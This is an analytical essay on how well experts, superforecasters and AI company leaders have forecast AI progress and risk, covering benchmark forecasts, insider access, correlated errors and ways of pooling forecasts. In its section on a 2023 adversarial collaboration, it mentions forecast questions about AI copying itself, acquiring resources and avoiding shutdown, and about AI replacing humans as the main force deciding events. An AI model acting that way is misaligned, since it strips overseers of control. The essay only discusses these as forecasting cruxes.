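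The same panel also forecast METR's time horizons, and these forecasts will be easier to check if they concern the horizon at an 80% success rate. METR's tests are unreliable above 16 hours, and the leading models have already reached that limit at a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still almost four doublings below it, a gap that would take about 15 months to close at four months per doubling.

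### How to compare the two groups directly

None of these contests scored safety researchers and capabilities researchers separately. The institute grouped people by field in 2022 and by profession in LEAP, and Epoch AI grouped them by their timelines. The institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration paired people who were worried about AI with people who weren't.

The easiest way to make the comparison would be to reuse data from the 2022 tournament. The institute already has the AI experts' forecasts and the publication records and work histories that its analysts used to classify applicants. Two people who hadn't seen the forecasts could label each AI expert as a safety researcher, a capabilities researcher, both or neither. The institute could then compare the probabilities each group gave to the four AI outcomes. The groups would be small, and four related questions can't establish much,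 but a rough answer would still be better than a guess based on who attends meetups.

A new contest could reveal much more, but its organisers would need to record which participants had seen unreleased models, because that knowledge alone can give away an answer. One forecaster who took part in both Hypermind and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. The organisers should also pay participants enough to make a real effort, since Steinhardt's experience suggests that experts look worse than they are when judged on casual remarks.

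The choice of questions matters even more than the number of participants, because questions with correlated errors add little evidence. Forty questions about language-model benchmarks provide only about as much evidence as two independent questions if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and almost as much as fourteen if the correlation is 0.05. To lower the correlation, the organisers would have to include tasks on which AI might fall short of expectations, such as resisting deliberate attempts to fool it, saving experienced programmers time or controlling a robot.

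Organizers could also ask forecasters which of two benchmarks will improve more over the next year. Expecting fast progress overall gives a forecaster no advantage here, because the general pace of progress affects both benchmarks. Capabilities researchers should do well if they know which obstacles are real. If safety researchers still did better, it would be hard to attribute their success to having expected fast progress at a time when progress was fast.

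## Do people inside AI companies have a separate advantage?

A safety researcher at Anthropic may have used a new model for months before an academic machine-learning researcher can try it. If the safety researcher then forecasts next year's benchmark scores more accurately, the reason may be early access rather than safety research.

### What access can reveal

Staff at the leading companies can see how well unreleased models perform, which experiments have failed, and how much computing power is on order.

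Results from unreleased models help most with forecasts of the next few months. In the AI Digest survey, for instance, OpenAI's announcement of o3 cut the error of the median FrontierMath forecast from about 30 points to about 10. An OpenAI employee who had seen o3's score a month early would have had that advantage over everyone else. But forecasters who knew the score still overestimated how much it would rise over the rest of the year.

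This kind of advantage shrinks as forecasts get longer. Suppose insiders see results four months before the public, everyone extends the same trend, and errors grow in proportion to the length of the extrapolation. For a question that resolves in *T* months, the insider extrapolates over *T* months and the outsider over *T* + 4, so the outsider's error is larger by a factor of

(*T* + 4) / *T*

That is 2.3 for a question three months away, 1.17 for one two years away and 1.03 for one ten years away.

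Knowing a company's spending plans should help for longer, since a large data centre takes a year or more to build. But companies announce many of their biggest deals, and Cotra's 2020 projections of spending, made from outside the companies, were fairly close. Failed experiments may be the most valuable secret, because companies rarely publish them and they can be an early sign of a slowdown. Someone who knows about a failure still has to judge how long the obstacle will last.

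### Forecasts by company leaders

The heads of AI companies have as much access as anyone, and some of them have made forecasts with dates.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result so far | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 at the latest | Missed across the industry, and probably at Anthropic | Outside commentators; Amodei disagreed |
| AI may write essentially all code (Amodei) | March 2025 | March 2026 | Unclear | Commentators, by guesswork |
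| "Powerful AI" arrives (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due | Nobody yet |
| Research assistant at the level of an intern (Altman) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI |
| AI agents improve faster (Meta executives) | Early 2026 | No date | Slower than expected by July 2026 | Zuckerberg |

Amodei made the best-known of these forecasts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code, whoever wrote it. On that reading he was wrong, and ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* describes the forecast as nowhere near coming true.

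Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets Amodei's prediction that AIs would write 90% of code as applying only to Anthropic's own code, and concludes that even this was probably false seven months later. Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% claim was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it works with.

Anthropic's later figures are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who created the company's programming tool Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But in June Anthropic said Claude had written over 80% of the code merged in May, and it would presumably have said so if the share had passed 90%. The two figures may count different things, such as all the code an engineer generates and the code that ends up in the product.

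If the share was still below 90% in May 2026, Anthropic took at least 14 months to reach a level that Amodei expected within six. But Anthropic also said that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025, so a prediction of little change would have been much further off than Amodei's.

Amodei's twelve-month forecast is harder to grade because he said only that it "may" happen. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the forecast a year later expecting it to look laughable, but found it more oversimplified than wrong. The post guessed, without measuring it, that AI was writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. Amodei had already made a new forecast at Davos in January 2026, saying the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most of software engineers' work. The later end of that range is January 2027.

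Amodei's forecast of "powerful AI" matters more. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so almost no outcome could contradict him. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast can be tested, and it will be wrong unless AI improves very quickly in the next few months. By Anthropic's own count, Claude leads only about a quarter of the company's AI development.

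### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set targets of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an AI that can handle whole research projects by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It used "research intern" to mean a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days.

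The announcement included figures that no outsider could have produced. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked, whereas before June they had worked less than the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at OpenAI's customer prices.

These figures measure how much researchers use the agents, not how much the agents achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 days of agents' work doesn't mean the agents could replace three researchers. OpenAI also reported that researchers were running more experiments than ever, but acknowledged that they had much more computing power than in 2025.

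The most relevant evidence is how often the agents succeed. OpenAI used another AI system to judge this and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the definition of an intern includes tasks several times as long. Human interns need help too, so whether the claim is fair depends on how much help an intern is allowed.

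The research intern was a target as well as a forecast. Altman could direct money and staff towards it, and his company decided what counted as reaching it. Amodei had some of the same influence over Anthropic's code, because he could encourage his engineers to use Claude. When leaders predict what their own companies will do, their accuracy partly reflects their power to make it happen, and that power doesn't help them predict what happens elsewhere.

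### Zuckerberg's disappointment

Early in 2026, Meta's executives were "super optimistic" about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and worried that the company would adapt too slowly. They acted on this forecast in May, when Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI. On July 2, Mark Zuckerberg told employees that progress on agents had not sped up over the previous four months as he had expected. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting, and The Straits Times published its report as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026).

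Zuckerberg's forecast included no number, so only he can say how far off it was. He also had a reason to blame the technology, since he was explaining a reorganisation that had gone badly. But the episode is useful evidence that company leaders can sincerely believe forecasts that are too optimistic, because Meta planned job cuts around its expectations and Zuckerberg admitted the error in a private meeting.

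What insiders see also depends on their company. In roughly the same months that Zuckerberg saw no acceleration, OpenAI's researchers were handing far more of their work to agents. Much of the optimism at Meta concerned Claude Code, a competitor's product that anyone could buy, so access to Meta's own models may not have mattered much. Zuckerberg then predicted more significant benefits from Meta's investments within three to six months, or by January 2027.

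### The Chicago Fed survey

A few leaders can't represent everyone who works at an AI company. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published a broader comparison, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour, so the answers were much more considered than in most surveys.

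Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance programmer and can finish years of research in months or days. Each scenario also covers creative work and robots. Participants then forecast economic growth overall and under each scenario. The table gives average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

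| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Yearly growth in 2025–29 if progress is rapid | Yearly growth in 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 38% | 46% | 16% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The groups largely agreed about capabilities. Their average probabilities for rapid progress differed by less than six percentage points, and the public's was the highest. Answers varied much more within each group. The middle half of the company staff and policy researchers gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%. When participants forecast growth without assuming any scenario, every group's median for the next few years was 2.4% or 2.5%. The groups disagreed more about the late 2040s, for which the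 staff and policy researchers forecast much faster growth than the economists did if AI progressed rapidly.

The survey shows no sign that inside access makes people expect much faster progress, but it is a weak test. Karger and colleagues combined company staff with policy researchers, which could hide a difference between them. The 52 people in the combined group gave rapid progress a 16.1% chance on average. If the policy researchers averaged 14%, as the economists did, the company staff averaged about 18%, the same as the public. If the policy researchers averaged only 5%, the company staff averaged 26%.

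The company staff were also an unusual sample. Karger and colleagues sent them about 2,200 invitations, including some duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. About four-fifths of the invitations went to people at private AI companies chosen for how much money they had raised, and many of those companies probably don't train leading models. Some of the 27 "insiders" may therefore have seen no more of the next generation of AI than academics had.

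When the LEAP panel answered a shorter version in February 2026, its industry and policy experts gave rapid progress a median probability of 23%, and its computer scientists gave it 15%. The difference is consistent with the idea that access leads people to expect faster progress, but LEAP also grouped industry experts with policy experts, and nobody yet knows which group's forecast was closer.

Parts of the slow scenario may already be out of date. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours is longer than the day-long jobs in that scenario. The comparison isn't conclusive, because METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work and Karger and colleagues required AI to be as cheap and reliable as people. But it does suggest that many participants, including those with access, underestimated progress in programming.

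The survey also shows that early access to AI models can settle little about the economy. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in company staff's and policy researchers' forecasts of economic growth for 2030. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario made up 14.3% of the variation, while disagreement about which scenario would happen made up only 0.5%. Most of the rest was each person's own uncertainty. The 14.3% figure may be somewhat too high, because two people could imagine different AI abilities under the same scenario. But if it is even roughly right, seeing the next model early would resolve very little of the dispute, which is mostly about how quickly businesses adopt AI and what happens when they do.

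### Should one discount for commercial interest?

Company leaders benefit from hype when they raise money. People who doubt that powerful AI is coming are also unlikely to start or run an AI company, so leaders may be too optimistic even when they are honest.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted both points in 2025 but still argued that leaders' views deserve some weight, because leaders know the most about the next generation of systems and had been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. He guessed that progress would take longer than they expected, perhaps by only a few years.

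Amodei's forecast about code fits this description well, at least for Anthropic. Todd's claim is harder to establish for leaders in general, because they mostly chose their own subjects and seldom gave probabilities, whereas machine-learning researchers and superforecasters gave probabilities for particular benchmarks. The claim also depends on which leaders one counts, since Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made a prediction for 2025 that proved mostly false.

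The leaders' public forecasts are also more extreme than what others in the industry seem to expect. Amodei suggested in May 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The company staff and policy researchers in the Chicago Fed survey gave a median forecast of 8% for 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues suggest that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme views, and that showing participants historical data may have made them too cautious. However, what a chief executive says in an interview may not reflect what the staff think.

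Commercial interest doesn't explain everything that insiders say. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same weekend OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by companies. Binding rules would cost OpenAI money, so Pachocki probably believes that progress is fast, even though warnings about powerful AI can also advertise it.

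However, insiders can be sincere and still be wrong. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial were not selling AI, yet they believed it had saved them time when it had slowed them down. OpenAI says that many of its staff feel agents are speeding up their research, and those staff could be making the same mistake. A reader who allows only for sales motives will therefore still trust insiders too much.

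### Telling access apart from expertise

Access and research field are separate, and forecasters can have any combination of the two.

| | Inside a leading AI company | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Carlsmith at Anthropic | Yudkowsky at MIRI |
| Machine-learning researchers | Wei at OpenAI | Most academics in Grace's surveys |

Comparing Carlsmith with the academics would mix the effect of working on safety with the effect of working at Anthropic. This is a realistic problem because AI companies employ many safety researchers, while their staff are probably under-represented in surveys of published authors. Some safety researchers outside these companies also have partial access to unreleased models, because METR and a few other organisations test certain models before release.

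A modest difference in access could produce a convincing false result. Suppose that access improves a forecaster's average Brier score by 0.10 on questions about the next six months, and that working on safety improves it by nothing. If 40% of the safety researchers in a contest have access and 5% of the machine-learning researchers do, the safety researchers will lead by

(0.40 − 0.05) × 0.10 = 0.035

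If safety researchers led only because they had seen unreleased results, their lead over enough questions would still look like good evidence that they are better forecasters. Comparing people with similar access would remove that lead. Giving everyone the same unreleased results before they answer would also remove it, though no company is likely to agree to that.

Safety researchers might also have better judgement but lose a contest because they have less access, for example if they work at universities and the capabilities researchers work at OpenAI. Questions about events several years away would reduce the problem whichever group has more access, but they can't be scored until those years have passed.

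People who change jobs offer another way to separate ability from access, because their ability stays much the same while their access changes. Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, so what he later saw there can't explain its accuracy. He wrote *AI 2027* after two years at the company, and events have so far moved more slowly than it predicted. One forecaster is too few to show that access doesn't help, and he had left a year before *AI 2027* came out. But his case is evidence that someone can predict AI progress well over five years without seeing any company's unreleased models.

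## How far should track records change whom one trusts?

People who have forecast AI progress well deserve more trust than people who have forecast it badly. How much more depends on how many independent tests they have passed, which is usually far fewer than the number of questions they answered.

### Questions that resolve together

Forecasting questions about AI tend to resolve in the same direction because their answers share causes. When companies buy much more computing power or find a better way to train models, scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge rise at about the same time. A forecaster who always predicts fast progress then looks skilled on every benchmark.

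Suppose AI progress over a decade is either fast or slow, with equal chances, and nobody can tell in advance which. In a fast decade AI reaches 89% of a list of milestones on time, and in a slow one only 11%. An optimist gives every milestone a 70% chance. In a fast decade, the optimist's expected Brier score is

0.89 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.11 × (0.7 − 0)² ≈ 0.13

In a fast decade, the optimist would score far better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time (lower scores are better). In a slow decade, the optimist would score about 0.45. The average over both kinds of decade is 0.29, so in the long run the optimist does worse than someone who always answers 50%. But people who live through only the fast decade will think the optimist is an excellent forecaster.

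In this example, the outcomes of any two milestones have a correlation of about 0.6. A standard formula converts a set of correlated questions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the average correlation between a forecaster's errors on any two of them. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For ten questions with a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives

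10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4 ≈ 1.6

So ten good forecasts are worth little more than one and a half.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the error on each question has variance *σ*², the average error over *n* questions has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*. Over *m* independent questions, the variance would be *σ*² / *m*. The effective number is the value of *m* that makes the two variances equal.

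Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same formula to panels of language models that judge other models' answers, and shows that the effective number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however large *n* becomes. With a correlation of 0.6 the limit is 1.67, so a hundred questions give hardly more information than ten. Detecting the small difference in skill between the forecasters who said 30% and 60% about an event with a true chance of 40% took 384 independent questions, so no list of questions would be long enough unless *ρ* were below 1/384, or about 0.003.

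The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration. The correlation is probably higher between two tests of language models than between a mathematics test and a race for robots. It also depends on when the questions resolve. Fifty forecasts for the end of 2025 all depend on what happened by then, whereas five forecasts a year over ten years would probably include some years when progress was disappointing. Few people have such a long record on AI, and those who do made most of their forecasts before anyone was scoring them.

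### What counts as a track record

Yudkowsky has claimed that he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, have good track records because some of their qualitative predictions proved accurate. In 2022 a critic objected that only a long series of scored probabilities, like those on Metaculus, counts as a track record. Pundits also claim to have foreseen events, and nobody can check those claims unless the pundits said beforehand how likely they thought the events were.

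Yudkowsky's defenders replied that this would ignore most of what we know about anyone's judgement. The chemist Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical bonds and later recommended huge doses of vitamin C on weak evidence. Both facts bear on how far to trust him, though neither is a probability. One defender guessed that a hundred forecasts of narrow benchmarks would supply only 1–10% of the evidence about how well someone reasons about human-level AI.

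They also complained of a double standard, because the critic had welcomed Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's qualitative failures but dismissed his qualitative successes. The critic answered that it is reasonable to point out someone's unscored mistakes when he advertises his foresight. That is reasonable, but the same check must then include his unscored successes. If it counts against Yudkowsky that he said in 2013 that neural networks had lost, an early bet on deep learning must count in favour of the people who made one.

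Bold calls can be stronger evidence than scored forecasts. Suppose 5% of machine-learning researchers worked on deep learning in 2010, but someone with real foresight would have had an 80% chance of doing so. By Bayes' rule, learning that a researcher worked on it would multiply the odds that they had foresight by 16. Yudkowsky's better forecast of the Olympiad gold medal only doubled the odds in his favour over Christiano. People are also less likely to risk their careers on a view just for show.

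However, both percentages are invented, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. A student who joined Hinton's laboratory because it was the nearest good one would have worked on neural networks with or without foresight, so the ratio for that student is close to 1 to 1. The calculation also leaves out the same person's other bold calls that failed. A Brier score doesn't depend on such guesses, although choosing the questions still takes judgement.

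Bets fall in between, because they have odds and a deadline but people choose which ones to take. Yudkowsky has acknowledged losing money by betting that AlphaGo would improve more slowly than it did. This partly answers Garfinkel's complaint that Yudkowsky doesn't publicly admit his misses.

It makes sense to count any prediction written down beforehand, as long as people who disagree about the forecaster could agree on whether the prediction failed. Yudkowsky's forecast of superhuman AI by about 2010 meets this standard. His view that human-level AI deserved serious attention doesn't, because nothing in the following years could have proved it wrong.

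### An adversarial collaboration in 2023

Even a perfect record on near-term forecasts may not settle the disputes people care about most. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify near-term events that could. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

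The institute recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had taken part in the institute's 2022 tournament and had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The study therefore compares people close to the safety community with superforecasters, and it offers little evidence about capabilities researchers.

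The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The project then ran for eight weeks:

1. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.
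2. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views.
3. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly events by 2030 whose outcome would change people's forecasts for 2100.
4. The organisers turned the most promising ideas into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

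The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the project's eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Argument explains little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4's release, and this shift would probably have changed their minds anyway. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

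Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides still disagreed, since by the end each could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other did. A few people were still unhappy with their opponents, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is. But the two sides had far more contact with each other than most people who disagree about AI ever have.

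### How much 2030 could settle

Forecasts of capabilities are a poor way to choose between the two groups, as the questions about 2030 show. The table gives each group's median answers to some of those questions. Before considering any of the events in them, the groups gave median forecasts of catastrophe of 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
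|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a milestone in programming | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their forecast of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
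| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

The groups had similar expectations about programming, so the result there can hardly show which group forecasts better. The sceptics expected more from AI in mathematics than the concerned group did. If OpenAI's recent manuscripts count as solving novel problems, the sceptics made the better forecast, but neither group thought this outcome had much bearing on the risk of catastrophe.

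One of the most useful questions was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The expected change is small partly because a consistent forecaster's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A sceptic who now says 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Growing worry among sceptics therefore cannot close much of the gap in expectation. The concerned group could close it by becoming reassured, but they would learn little from seven uneventful years about the seventy after that.

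There may also have been better questions that nobody thought of. The forecasts were not very stable either. The concerned group's median for the METR finding was 25% when they had about an hour to consider it, but 40% when they spent ten minutes on a nearly identical question.

The 5% figure measures how much the participants would change their own minds, but an outsider could learn more. Suppose an outsider treats the two groups as rival theories and trusts them equally, which gives a pooled forecast of catastrophe of about 12%. The concerned group thought the METR finding was 25 times as likely as the sceptics did. If METR reported it, the outsider's trust in the concerned group would rise from 50% to 96%, and the pooled forecast would double to about 24%. If there were no such finding by 2030, the pooled forecast would fall only to about 10%.

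But this assumes that a group that is right about one thing is right about everything, and the groups' other answers suggest otherwise. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

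The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Someone with either starting point can be excellent at predicting benchmark scores. Someone who correctly predicts self-copying AI for 2029 has shown good judgement about AI, but could still be badly wrong about whether everyone would die.

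The 2022 tournament offers a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' forecasts of long-term risks with their accuracy on the 38 questions whose answers are known. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not systematically more or less worried.

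This result is weaker than it looks because the 38 questions also covered nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so the scores partly measured skill on subjects other than AI. The participants' accuracy also differed so little that luck could have hidden a real link. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether human-level AI exists by then. For now, neither side of the argument about catastrophe can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

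### Pooling forecasts

Somebody who can't tell which forecaster is right can combine their forecasts instead of choosing between them. Suppose two people whom you trust equally give an event a 10% and a 50% chance. The simplest way is to average the probabilities:

(10% + 50%) / 2 = 30%

Another is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1/9, and 50% means odds of 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are −2.20 and 0, and their average is −1.10. That corresponds to odds of 1/3, or a probability of 25%.

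Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds treat small probabilities very differently. Lowering one forecast from 1% to 0.1% hardly changes an average of probabilities, but in log-odds it is about as big a step as going from 50% to 9%. Pooling the adversarial collaboration's final medians, 20% and 0.12%, gives 10% when averaging probabilities and 1.7% when averaging log-odds. Somebody deciding how seriously to take AI risk could therefore get answers that differ almost sixfold depending on the method.

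Averaging two forecasters' probabilities is correct if one of them has the right model of the world and you have no idea which. Averaging their log-odds makes sense if both have some real information and have thought carefully about how small their small probabilities are. That second condition seems doubtful for AI catastrophe. The sceptics' lowest initial forecast was one in a billion. Averaging that with 50% gives 25% using probabilities but about 0.003% using log-odds, so one person's overconfidence would almost decide the log-odds result.

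Both methods go wrong if several forecasters share one source. Suppose a second person also says 50%, but only because they read the same report as the first. Averaging the probabilities then gives 37% instead of 30%, although nobody has learned anything new. If nine people repeat the report's 50%, the average is 46%.

Double-counting does more damage when people add up evidence instead of averaging. Suppose everybody would have started at 10%, and three forecasters who have looked into the question each say 50%. Each has apparently found evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by nine, from 1/9 to 1. If they found separate evidence, the odds should be

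(1/9) × 9 × 9 × 9 = 81

which is a probability of almost 99%. If all three read the same report, the right answer is still 50%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the formula for effective numbers makes three forecasters worth 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds by 9 to the power of 1.5, which is 27, gives odds of 3, or 75%.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) sets out this relationship mathematically. Each independent expert adds their full weight, but any number of exact copies count for no more than one expert. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explained why adding an expert who resembles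 the others usually helps very little.

Averaging forecasts is still worthwhile with only a few forecasters. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that averages of professional forecasts improve as more people join, but the gain from each extra person shrinks quickly. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that when people see each other's predictions, as they might in a discussion, their predictions become more correlated and the crowd can become less accurate.

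People who forecast AI catastrophe may share errors. The concerned group in the 2023 study came largely through one foundation and its contacts, and the sceptics had all spent months in the same tournament. If errors within each group had a correlation of 0.5, each group of 11 would provide less information than two independent forecasters. It would be better to ask everyone where their number came from, group people who rely on the same source, and give each source one vote. This is hard to do well because people absorb their friends' opinions without noticing.

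### Whom to defer to

Pooling requires deciding how much weight to give each person. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky should get no more weight than anyone else who is intelligent and has spent a long time thinking about AI risk. He worried that many people, especially newcomers, were more frightened than they needed to be because they relied on Yudkowsky, either directly or through others who did.

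Garfinkel thought it would be better, though still not ideal, to rely on the average view of well-informed people. Some of them deserve more weight than others, and selection effects may make the group more worried than it should be.

His advice doesn't depend much on whether his list of Yudkowsky's errors was fair. Relying on one person means accepting all their mistakes, even if they are somewhat better than average. Averaging the forecasts of two independent, equally skilled people halves the variance of the error. Yudkowsky alone would match that only if his errors had half the variance of other people's, and nothing in his record so far could establish such a large advantage. Averaging helps less if the other forecasters largely agree because they copied each other.

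Ngo objected that Garfinkel was asking the wrong question. He thought people should defer mainly about which ideas to take seriously, and he considered Yudkowsky among the best few thinkers in the world at judging that. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but suggested correcting for that and giving significant weight to his whole worldview. A person's views depend on one another, so someone who accepts Yudkowsky's probability of catastrophe but ignores his pessimism about most ways of preventing it may end up with a plan that neither Yudkowsky nor his critics would support.

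Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker is different from having accurate probabilities. Most people in the community already took AI risk seriously, so they needed to know whether the chance of catastrophe was nearer 5% or 99%. Even a mixed track record is relevant here, because past overconfidence affects how far to trust someone's estimate of that chance.

Another commenter gave an example in which the exact probability seems to matter a lot. Pandemic prevention can save humanity only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99.99%, roughly the figure the commenter attributed to Yudkowsky, should value pandemic prevention about 5,000 times less than someone who says 50%.

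That is true for someone who adopts Yudkowsky's number, but much less true for someone who gives it 30% of the weight and gives the rest to a forecaster who says 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 65%, and would still give 63.5% if Yudkowsky had said 95%. Averaging log-odds gives 94% with his actual number and 71% with 95%. So Ngo is right that an extreme number does limited harm if readers give it partial weight and average probabilities. Garfinkel's warning matters most for people who defer completely or average log-odds.

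In practice, people mostly defer to people like themselves. In the adversarial collaboration, the most informative question resolving by 2030 for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. If three of the five named safety researchers halved their forecasts, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect peers whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. That is sensible for each individual, but it means one side's good track record may do little to persuade the other.

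Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions unrelated to AI. In 2026 a critic argued that a good record deserves deference only in the field where someone earned it, and pointed to superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmarks. The critic added that becoming a superforecaster is a much weaker test of good judgement than becoming a mathematician is of being right about mathematics. The critic also said superforecasters' usual argument, that new technologies rarely cause extinction, fails if AI is more like a new species than a new tool.

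A defender of superforecasters called these criticisms fair but argued that AI's future depends on regulation and business as well as technology, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. When no expert is clearly reliable, people tend to give more weight to their own opinions, which may be no better. The defender preferred to start from the superforecasters' estimates and move towards those of AI specialists only as far as the specialists' better results justify.

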